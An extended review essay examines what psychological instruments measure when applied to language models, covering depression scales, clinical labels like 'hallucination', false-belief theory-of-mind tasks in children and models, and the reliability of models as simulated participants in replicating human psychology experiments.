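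Researchers could test this directly by giving models the depression scale in one conversation and messages from discouraged users in others. Raters who didn't know the scores would judge how hopeless the replies were. Researchers could also show a model a distressing story and check whether both its anxiety score and its advice change. The result would be useful for understanding long conversations, but it wouldn't show that the score predicts anything when the story isn't in the conversation.

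The third reading needs much more evidence. The DSM requires that symptoms cause significant distress or impairment, so having enough symptoms doesn't by itself qualify a person for a diagnosis. Researchers can measure impairment in a model, for instance by checking whether it abandons tasks it can finish. They have no accepted way to establish distress, and a questionnaire isn't enough because the model has learned from many human descriptions of distress. They would also need to find something that persists across prompts and produces the behaviour, such as an internal pattern whose removal ends the impairment.

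Most human diagnoses haven't met the zone-of-rarity standard, so it would be unfair to also demand it here. But those diagnoses are useful, whereas a developer can't yet use a model's depression score to predict what will happen to the model or decide how to fix it. Fedorinina and colleagues call their clinical terms metaphorical, but readers can easily miss that qualification when the title asks whether their chatbot has depression, just as many readers of the DSM miss its warnings.

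### Disorder names for AI failures

Some researchers go further and classify AI failures in the style of the DSM, with named disorders, symptoms and treatments. These names can lead to the same circular explanations. Suppose a taxonomy defines "compulsive agreement disorder" as frequently endorsing users' false claims. Telling a developer that a model has this disorder doesn't explain why it endorsed a false claim.

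Kendell and Jablensky's idea of usefulness is a fair test of such a category. Models that meet the definition should share something the definition doesn't mention, such as another failure that tends to accompany the first or a change in training that fixes both. If they don't, a plain description like "agrees with false claims" is just as informative and less likely to mislead. A long checklist would also repeat the problem with the depression diagnosis, because two models could receive the same diagnosis for largely different failures.

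AI researchers use "hallucination" more than any other clinical word. In medicine, it means perceiving something that isn't there. A chatbot that invents a citation hasn't perceived anything, and it picks each token by the same procedure whether or not the resulting citation exists. An output usually counts as a hallucination because it is false or unsupported, which people establish by checking it against the world or a source document. The word describes a kind of error. Saying that a model invented a citation because it hallucinates explains nothing unless researchers can identify a distinct process behind such errors.

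The label is still useful for warning users and for organizing research on made-up facts. It is less useful for choosing a remedy, because it doesn't distinguish between the causes of a false sentence. Giving a model reliable documents may help if it lacks the information, but if it is agreeing with a user's mistake, it probably needs different training. Medicine once had a similar problem because many fevers look alike, and doctors now tell them apart by the organisms that cause them.

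## What false-belief tasks measure

A model's score on a depression scale depends on what it claims about itself. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others, have right answers, so a model can't raise its score by describing itself favorably. But it might answer correctly without attributing a belief to anyone. Psychologists disagree about what a correct answer shows even in children.

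### Two tasks for young children

The usual tests are false-belief tasks. In the unexpected-transfer task, Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the chocolate to a box. The researcher asks where Sally will look for the chocolate when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it. In the unexpected-contents task, a child opens a crayon box and finds sweets inside. The researcher asks what someone who hasn't looked inside will think the box contains, and the right answer is crayons.

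Most children pass the task from about the age of four. Younger children say that Sally will look in the box, where the chocolate really is, according to *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task*.

The task works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had not moved the chocolate, a child could predict where Sally would look just by knowing where the chocolate was. Once Anne has moved it, the child's knowledge and Sally's belief lead to different answers. When a child answers "basket", psychologists infer that the child attributed a false belief to Sally, and from this that the child has a theory of mind.

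Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, argue that passing the task takes more than theory of mind. A child has to follow a story about two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail similar tasks that involve no beliefs. In the "screens" task, a researcher puts a marble in a box and hides the box behind a screen, then puts a second marble in a copy of the box and moves that marble to a basket. Three-year-olds answer incorrectly when asked where the hidden marble is.

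They also argue that children who fail false-belief tasks can still reason about minds. In one experiment, two-year-olds needed a parent's help to reach a toy on a high shelf. The children named the toy and pointed to it more often if the parent hadn't seen where it went.

Self-control may matter too, because a child has to resist naming the chocolate's real location. In a study of 56 children, Perner, Lang and Kloo, in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, found a correlation of .65 between performance on false-belief tasks and on a card-sorting task that tests this kind of control. But the correlation was just as high when children had to explain a character's action, which is supposed to take less self-control than predicting it. So the need to suppress an obvious answer probably doesn't fully explain the correlation.

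Failing a false-belief task is weak evidence that a child lacks a theory of mind. Bloom and German still consider success informative, and write that it would be big news if a chimpanzee passed. But success is informative only if there is no easier way to pass, and whether language models have an easier way is the main point in dispute.

### Where infants look

If three-year-olds fail because the task is too demanding, a simpler test might reveal the ability at a younger age. Onishi and Baillargeon measured how long 15-month-olds looked at an actor searching for a toy that had moved while she was away. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes how the infants looked longer, as if surprised, when she searched in the new location than when she searched where she had left it. They may have expected her to act on a false belief, but Powell, Hobbs and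 colleagues (2017) note that infants could pass some tasks of this kind by tracking only whether someone knows something.

Southgate, Senju and Csibra tested in 2007 whether two-year-olds would look toward the place where a mistaken person was about to reach. Most of the 20 children they analysed did. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues repeated the study in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), working with two of the original researchers and using the original videos. They tested 160 children, of whom 49 met the conditions for the main analysis. Only 22 of the 49 looked to the correct side first, about as many as would be expected by chance.

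The children also did little better than chance in a practice trial in which the actor had seen where the ball was (49 of 90 looked to the correct side). The procedure apparently didn't prompt them to predict anything, so it can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

Other attempts have had similar results. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* reports that only one of four tasks based on anticipatory looks replicated, and that it too failed after the researchers removed confounds. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, used an easier test of whether people's looks differ depending on whether an actor knows where something is. The looks of 703 adults differed, but those of 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted. The case for theory of mind in infancy is much weaker than it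 seemed in 2007, though most of these failures concern anticipatory looks rather than the surprise that Onishi and Baillargeon measured.

### Tests that hardly correlate

If theory of mind is one ability, people who do well on one test of it should tend to do well on others. Two popular tests for older children and adults are Strange Stories, in which people explain why a character lied or joked, and Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which they judge feelings from photographs of eyes. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* reports that scores on the two correlated only .089 on average across 27 samples, so they share less than 1% of their variance. Warnell and Redcay gave adults a wider range of tests and found correlations between −.115 and .125.

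Correlations between theory of mind tests may be weak partly because many adults get nearly everything right on them. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (2024) gave 207 people tests on which adults' scores do vary. Most correlations were still very weak, but three tests that involve explaining characters' actions in a story shared a factor. Children's results on different explicit false-belief tasks also correlate at around age four. So the basic tasks probably measure something in common, but a high score on them is weak evidence of how well someone reads faces.

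### Kosinski's passes and Ullman's alterations

Michal Kosinski gave both kinds of false-belief task to 11 language models. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 did best, scoring 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks don't measure it in people.

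Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had already replied to an early version of Kosinski's study, in which GPT-3.5 did best. One of Kosinski's stories describes a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of being the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was transparent and Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability.

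The table shows why a researcher needs both versions.

| How the respondent answers | Ordinary bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what Sam can know | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Follows the familiar story, in which the label misleads | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Reports what is really in the bag | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| GPT-3.5's answer | Chocolate | Chocolate |

A respondent that answers "popcorn" for the transparent bag is not just repeating the answer from the familiar story, but it could be ignoring Sam and reporting the contents. Only the combination of "chocolate" for the ordinary bag and "popcorn" for the transparent one fits belief tracking without also fitting either repetition of the story or reporting of the contents.

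GPT-3.5's answers fit the familiar story, but other mistakes could produce them. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, made small changes to the transparent-container story and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is inside. A model could make this mistake and still be able to track beliefs, just as a three-year-old can fail a false-belief task for reasons unrelated to beliefs. The story's wording may also mislead. Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect a story to mention only what matters, so a sentence about Sam reading the label suggests that the label matters.

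Another of Ullman's alterations avoids the problem of transparency. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. Both come back, and the question is where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark moved it himself, so the correct answer is the box, but GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%. It seems to have learned that characters in such stories look in the wrong place.

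In 2024, Strachan and colleagues tested models on a wider set of abilities. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. They also gave altered stories to people, who did worse on them than on the originals but still much better than the models. Ullman's alterations are therefore less trivial than the title of his paper suggests.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

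Newer models handle most of these alterations. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave classic tests to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all reason at length before answering, and the models made almost no mistakes. The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, because the published ones might be in the training data. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box with toys inside and "nike shoes" on the label. Claude, GPT-5 and R1 got full marks on this story, but Claude got only half marks with its reasoning turned off.

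Nearly every model failed on two of the new stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. The models wrongly answered that Adu would look in the bag when he came back, and only GPT-5 scored at least half marks. In the other story, the flower sits in plain view, first on a chest and then on a suitcase, and every model scored zero. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the scene.

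The models' answers may be due to how the stories are written. Neither story says that Adu looks around the room, and both end by saying that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, so "in the bag" is a reasonable answer about what he thinks as he walks through the door. Ullman's version with the cat on a basket included the sentence "John looks around the room", which makes the intended answer much clearer. De Haan and colleagues didn't give their stories to people, so nobody knows how many people would answer as the models did.

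Stories in which the character's belief is true provide a clearer warning. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues used reworded Sally–Anne stories.

| Model | Correct when the belief is false | Correct when the belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

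A model that assumed every character was mistaken would score 100% on false-belief stories and 0% on true-belief stories. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini moved toward that pattern, but the full o1 model did not, as its true-belief score rose from 37% to 49%. A researcher who gave o1-preview only false-belief stories would have reported a perfect score.

Short stories also leave out most of what people use theory of mind for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates literal theory of mind (predicting what others think or will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to those predictions). It concludes that models' predictions don't consistently match their actions.

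A newer test measures functional theory of mind more directly. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) required models to plan and act so that another agent would end up with a particular belief. Creating false beliefs was harder than creating true ones for both models and people, though the gap varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs, so a 90% success rate with true beliefs would correspond to about 60% with false ones. Memorized stories help little in this task because the model has to bring the belief about. General planning skill does help, so this test isn't a pure measure of theory of mind either.

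Models do much worse when the test uses pictures. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models the Director Task, in which someone asks for an object but can't see everything the participant sees. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models ignored the other person's viewpoint on 78% of trials. Reasoning helped several models considerably. In a second test, the models described the movements of animated triangles, and none resembled typical adults on both tests. Poor vision could explain some of these errors, but models that pass tests based on written stories evidently don't always pass other tests.

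Models also have trouble with longer stories, though not necessarily because they reason poorly about beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) cites work from 2024 and 2025 in which leading models still scored well below people on stories with more events and characters. A model that loses track of where an object is will also get the characters' beliefs about it wrong. The paper therefore proposes first checking whether a model has the story's facts right, and counting its errors about beliefs as evidence of poor reasoning about beliefs only if it does.

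### From passing to having a theory of mind

The argument that models have a theory of mind can be set out in three premises:

1. Current models pass false-belief tasks.
2. A respondent that passes must be attributing false beliefs.
3. A respondent that attributes false beliefs has a theory of mind.

The first premise is now largely true of short written stories. It was doubtful when Ullman wrote, and Ullman expected that to change.

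The second is harder to defend. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test in which an animal sees itself in a mirror with a red dot on its forehead. An animal that touches its own forehead seems to recognize itself. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would also pass, without recognizing anything, but this wouldn't make the test a bad one for animals. Language models have more opportunity than children to learn such a shortcut, because their training data contain many Sally–Anne stories. In de Haan and colleagues' study, the reasoning of some models even described the task as a classic false-belief test.

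Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. The first is matching human behaviour, or giving the answers people give. The second is matching human computation, or inferring what someone believes from what they do by the same process people use. Kosinski's results are evidence of the first, and Ullman's alterations were meant to test the second. Hu and colleagues think researchers should aim for the second.

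In a task by Birch and Bloom, people estimate how likely a character who is mistaken about an object's location is to look for it in each of several containers. Adults who know where the object is tend to let that knowledge affect their estimates. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) found no such effect in GPT-5, which assigned almost 100% probability to the container where the character had put the object. GPT-5's answers were better than people's, which suggests that it reaches them differently.

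A language model could attribute beliefs without doing it the way people do, just as a pocket calculator multiplies without using human methods. Psychologists also haven't settled whether people work out what others believe by applying a theory of how minds work, imagining themselves in the other person's place, or responding directly to cues. A model therefore needs to match human computation only if researchers want to use it to study human minds. To show that it can attribute beliefs, it needs a method, human or not, that works on new cases for the right reason.

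Examining a model's internals can provide evidence about that method. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) used stories designed so that the shortcuts Ullman identified would fail. It found that models store what a character believes and what is true in the same place, and keep them apart by how they route information. A model that only followed a familiar story wouldn't need to keep them apart, so the finding supports the second premise for the models studied. Behavioural tests alone could not have provided this evidence.

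Whether the third premise is true depends on what "theory of mind" covers. If the term means the ability to represent a false belief, the premise is true by definition. If it means the range of social understanding that people usually have in mind, the premise is false even for people, because their scores on different tests hardly correlate.

### The charge of a double standard

Psychologists credit a four-year-old who answers a false-belief task correctly with understanding false beliefs. Ullman argues that denying a model the same credit need not be prejudice, because people judge minds by more than answers to one test. Children receive vastly less language than a model does, and researchers have reason to think that their minds are built differently from a model's. A four-year-old also pretends, follows other people's gaze and adjusts requests to what a parent has seen. On Cronbach and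 Meehl's account of validity, the same answer can therefore support the conclusion that a child understands false beliefs without supporting that conclusion about a model.

This reply justifies asking for more evidence from models, but not dismissing whatever evidence they produce. Ullman recommends starting from a strong presumption that models lack a theory of mind. That presumption was sensible for GPT-3.5, which failed the task when the bag was made transparent, but it is harder to maintain for models that pass most newly written alterations of the task.

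A fair comparison also requires excusing the same mistakes in children and models. Four- and five-year-olds who pass false-belief tasks often fail the true-belief versions, just as o1-preview did. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, suggest that the children understand beliefs but are misled because such an easy question seems odd. A reasoning model may likewise respond as if the question were a trick. Researchers could test this explanation in both groups by making the question more natural, for example by giving the character an ordinary reason to come back for the chocolate. If true-belief scores then rose in children but not in models, researchers would have good reason to treat the two groups' mistakes differently.

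## Published effects that failed to replicate in people

The finding about two-year-olds' anticipatory looks is one of many in psychology that other researchers couldn't reproduce. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The replications' effects were, on average, half as large as the original effects.

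*Many Labs 2*, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2018, tested fewer findings with far more people. It covered 28 findings and 15,305 people in 125 samples, with each finding tested in about half of the samples. Fifteen of the 28 (54%) replicated, meaning the new study found a significant effect in the original direction. Fourteen still did under a much stricter threshold (p < .0001). With samples this large, chance can't explain most of the failures.

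Researchers usually attribute failed replications to publication bias, small samples and p-hacking. Journals prefer significant results, so studies that find nothing often go unpublished. Small samples make the published effects look larger than they are. With 20 people per group, two averages have to differ by about 0.64 standard deviations to reach significance, so if the true difference is 0.3, every significant study will overstate it at least twofold. P-hacking produces false positives, since someone who tries five independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist has a 23% chance of getting at least one significant result.

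### Three explanations for a match

Researchers now repeat published experiments with language models in place of people. They usually give the model a persona prompt, show it the materials for one condition and ask for a response. After hundreds of such runs, they compare the conditions as the original study did. If the published effect appears, there are at least three possible explanations:

- **The model has learned how people behave.** It would then also predict experiments that nobody has published.
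- **The model has learned about the study.** Textbooks, news stories and later papers repeat a famous finding for years, and a failed replication usually gets less attention.
- **The model exaggerates differences between conditions.** If its answers hardly vary from run to run, even a trivial shift will be statistically significant.

A model that reproduces an effect that is real in people may have learned how people behave, learned the published result, or exaggerated differences, and the reproduction can't show which. An effect that failed to replicate in thousands of people is more informative, because a model that had learned only how people behave shouldn't show it, but it might appear under either of the other two explanations.

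Few researchers have checked for the second explanation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, only one of which tested models on new scenarios. Hullman and colleagues argue that success on known experiments supports conclusions about other experiments only if none of the relevant scenarios were in the training data. Outsiders can't check this for most leading models, because companies don't publish the data.

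### Reproduction rates in two large studies

*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) repeated 45 experiments from recent issues of the *Journal of Marketing*, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering as 19,447 simulated participants matched to the original samples in number and characteristics. The model reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%), the differences made by a single factor, such as whether a package design is simple or complex. It reproduced only 6 of 22 interactions (27%), in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

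The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that the model remembered the papers. When asked, the model answered that it wasn't familiar with them, but a model's report about its own training is weak evidence. The researchers also gave it a multiple-choice test on five of the articles, in which it had to tell a verbatim passage from three paraphrases. Most of its answers were wrong, which suggests that it hadn't memorized the text, but it could still have learned the findings from an abstract or a news story.

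The model did worse on null findings, which Yeykelis and colleagues counted as reproduced if the model also showed no significant effect. It reproduced 75 of the 102 findings that were significant in people (74%), but only 10 of the 24 with an original p-value above .1. It produced a significant effect for the other 14 (58% of the 24), so it often produced an effect whether or not the original study had found one.

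In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals with language models in place of the human participants. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 reproduced 73–81% of the main effects and 46–63% of the interactions. Where the original studies had found no significant effect, the models produced one 68–83% of the time.

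The models' effects were also about two to three times as large as the published ones on the Fisher z scale, a transformed version of the correlation. For a published correlation of .20, the models' correlation would be about .38 to .54. Since published effects are often too large, the gap between the models and people's real behaviour may be even wider.

Cui and colleagues suggest that models may detect real effects that noise in the human data hid, and the models' results did have narrower confidence intervals. This probably explains some cases, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. It could explain all of them only if most of the original null findings were false negatives.

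Some researchers now train models directly on such experiments. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) includes 63 studies from Cui and colleagues' collection in its training data, using simulated respondents. If some of the published effects are false, the model will learn to reproduce them anyway, so its results will not be evidence that those effects are real in people.

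### Experiments with a known human outcome

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, gave GPT-3.5 the 14 experiments from *Many Labs 2* that they could present as text, running each about 1,000 times. They could analyse only eight. The table shows the six with comparable effect sizes, in standard deviations. A negative number means the effect was in the opposite direction to the original finding.

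| Finding | Original | *Many Labs 2* | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that nature is orderly makes people keener to pursue their goals | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Describing people as "consumers" lowers trust in them | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| People overestimate how many others would make their choice about a traffic fine | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Students expect a teacher to call on them more if they haven't prepared | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 |
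| An expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 |
| A parent with extreme good and bad qualities is likelier both to win and to lose custody | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 |

The first and last effects failed to replicate in people, as did the two effects not shown. GPT-3.5 reproduced two of the four effects that replicated in people and one of the four that did not, the custody effect. *Many Labs 2* had found that this effect went slightly the other way. Either knowledge of the original paper or a tendency to exaggerate could explain GPT-3.5's result.

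Counting successes hides the size of the effects. In the "consumers" study, GPT-3.5's effect of 0.11 was almost identical to the 0.12 in people, but it counted as a failure because 1,000 runs were too few to make it significant. The scarf study counted as a success with an effect of 9.25, which is far too large for human behaviour. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of answers, so it becomes very large when nearly every run gives the same answer.

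Park and colleagues couldn't analyse the other six experiments because GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time. One tested whether people are more willing to travel to another shop for a discount on a cheap item than for the same discount on an expensive one. People showed this effect in *Many Labs 2*, but GPT-3.5 chose to travel in all 1,040 runs, whatever the item. The original study, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is among the best known in psychology, so GPT-3.5 evidently didn't reproduce every finding that was probably in its training data. In another experiment, its political self-rating was strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs, but strongly liberal in 99.3% when the options were reversed, which is a response bias toward the last option.

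In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify studies that deserve a replication with people. They ran GPT-4o and three small open models on 14 *Many Labs 2* experiments, of which nine had replicated in people and five had not. Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of effects the model reproduced that also replicated in people) and recall (the share of effects that replicated in people that the model also reproduced). Their main result was an F1 of .77 for Mistral 7B at a temperature of 1.

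That score is less impressive than it seems, because predicting that every study would replicate gives a recall of 1, a precision of 9/14 and an F1 of .78. Mistral's precision and recall imply that it reproduced five of seven effects that held and one of four that failed. A model that picked six of those 11 effects at random would do at least as well about one time in five. At the same temperature, GPT-4o reproduced a larger share of the effects that failed (three of four) than of those that held (two of six).

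The results also depended heavily on temperature. At the two lowest temperatures, Saynova and colleagues found 12 effects larger than 4 standard deviations, including one of 21.6, while no effect in *Many Labs 2* was larger than 2. In three cases, an effect was significant in one direction at one temperature and significant in the opposite direction at another. Choosing the temperature after seeing the results would be another form of p-hacking.

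More varied personas don't clearly solve the problem. In a pilot study reported in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier gave simulated participants demographic and personality profiles. The models' results agreed with *Many Labs 2* for 55.6% of the effects that had replicated in people, but for only 14.3% of those that had failed to replicate. The 14.3% figure suggests that models often show effects where people don't, though some of those effects may have been in the opposite direction to the original finding.

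*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) avoided doubtful findings by testing ten models on 45 hypotheses from 12 studies, each supported by later, independent research on people. In 50% of comparisons where people had shown an effect, the simulated participants showed no effect or the opposite one. For example, people tend to choose a sure option when a problem mentions lives saved and a gamble when it mentions lives lost, but models often chose the sure option in both cases.

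These are famous effects, so the models had probably read about many of them. The result therefore counts against both the idea that models simply repeat published findings and the idea that they behave like people. It can't show how often models reproduce false effects, because the benchmark doesn't score any. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones might do better. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the largest Qwen model reproduced seven of nine operations-management experiments, while a much smaller one reproduced only three. But a larger model may have learned more about both human behavior and published research.

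The models were worse at matching the size of effects. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the published figures. In one study, students thought that their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. The models showed a gap of 0.63 points, compared with 1.71 in the original study, but later studies of people also found a smaller effect.

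### How little a match can tell

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 published effects and half of them are true, roughly the share that replicated in *Many Labs 2*. Suppose also that the model reproduces 80% of the true effects and 60% of the false ones.

| | Model shows the effect | Model doesn't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| False effects | 30 | 20 | 50 |

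The model reproduces 70 of the 100 effects, which is close to the rates in the large studies. But only 40 of those 70 are true, so when the model reproduces an effect, the probability that the effect is true rises from 50% to just 57%. If 36% of the effects were true instead of 50%, the probability would rise to 43%.

A replication with people is much more informative than one with a language model. If it detects 90% of true effects and wrongly confirms 2.5% of false ones, a success raises the probability that an effect is real from 50% to 97%. The difference comes almost entirely from how often each method confirms false effects, so a model's reproduction rate means little unless researchers also report how often the model shows effects that aren't real.

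Simulating more participants doesn't help, because the 60% comes from what the model has learned and not from sampling error. A second model with the same rates would raise the probability to 64% if its mistakes were independent of the first model's. They probably aren't, since the two models would have learned from much of the same text.

Nobody knows the real rates, because the tests with known outcomes include only a few failed effects and the results for Mistral and GPT-4o point in opposite directions. A much larger set of failed replications would help, preferably including some completed after the model's training ended.

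### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

The best evidence that models have learned more than what is in the literature comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The experiments were preregistered, which limits flexible analysis. GPT-4 simulated the participants, and its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. The correlation was .85 in an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues.

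The correlation remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the papers can't explain it. GPT-4 must have learned something general about how Americans respond to different messages and questions. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, an error that doesn't lower a correlation. Suppose four messages change people's opinions by 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts changes of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is perfect, but the model wrongly predicts that the first message works. A model can therefore rank effects well and still produce many false positives. This would explain how the strong correlation is consistent with the many significant results that Cui and colleagues found for null effects.

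A better use of models may be to rank published effects by predicted size and repeat the weakest first, instead of asking whether each simulated effect is significant. The applications Ashokkumar and colleagues assessed include identifying effects that need replication. They also tested predictions for 15 "megastudies", which compare many interventions at once. The predictions correlated less strongly with the results there, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

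Language models can also forecast results without simulating the participants. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked for predictions about a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4 predicted the results as well as 119 human experts did, but GPT-3.5 did not.

The marketing study also offers indirect support. Claude reproduced 83% of the findings with original p-values below .001, but only 57% of those between .001 and .05. Findings with very low p-values also tend to replicate better in people, so Claude's success may have depended on whether an effect was real. But such effects are often large and easy to guess from the materials, which could instead explain why Claude reproduced more of them.

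Language models don't always exaggerate human effects, and in one experiment a newer model came close to the human effect size. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried a credibility label. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, but 16.8% in a small Llama model's.

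An unpublished experiment may still resemble published ones, so a model that succeeds on it could fail on something unfamiliar. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of moral scenarios. On a scale where negative numbers mean immoral, people gave cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" an average rating of −2.94, and cutting it off "to shave him" 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were −3.90 and −3.82, so it seems to have responded to the familiar wording. It is a small, older model, and the test would be worth repeating with current ones.

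### Findings about models that failed to replicate

Research on language models has similar problems. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested five published claims about how prompts affect models' answers, using six models and 750 hand-checked reasoning tasks.

| Change to the prompt | Original claim | Replication |
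|---|---|---|
| Adding "Let's think step by step" | 36% average improvement in accuracy | No average improvement |
| Telling the model that it is an expert | Better answers 48.5% of the time | 1% improvement, not significant |
| Describing the user as very uneducated | Less accurate answers | No significant difference |
| Adding an emotional appeal, such as "This is very important to my career" | 115% relative improvement | 1% improvement, not significant |
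| Repeating the task | 2.5–2.9% average gain in accuracy | Significant gain only in the two Llama 3 models |

Some of the causes are familiar from psychology. The 115% figure for emotional appeals came from the most successful of 11 phrases. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the original results over all 11, the improvement on the same group of tasks was 4.42%. The study of emotional appeals used just 45 tasks, and the study of repetition used 112 for some of its models. Other causes are specific to AI research, such as faulty test questions. In one popular benchmark, 10.9% of the questions had punctuation errors.

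Some of these failures count less against the original studies than others. The study of expert prompts measured the general quality of answers, while Vaugrante and colleagues measured only accuracy, so both results could be right. The claim about uneducated users came from questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, whereas the replication used reasoning tasks. With 150 tasks per benchmark, a comparison for a single model could also miss a difference of several percentage points. The combined results are precise enough to rule out an average improvement close to 36%, but not one of about one percentage point.

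Models also change much faster than people. Many newer models reason step by step without being told to, so the instruction may have helped older models and become unnecessary. Vaugrante and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the instruction also didn't help GPT-3.5, which often answers without such reasoning. Researchers can settle the question by repeating the original tasks on the original model and a new one. If the effect appears only in the original model, the finding was true but is out of date. If it appears in neither, it was probably never real.
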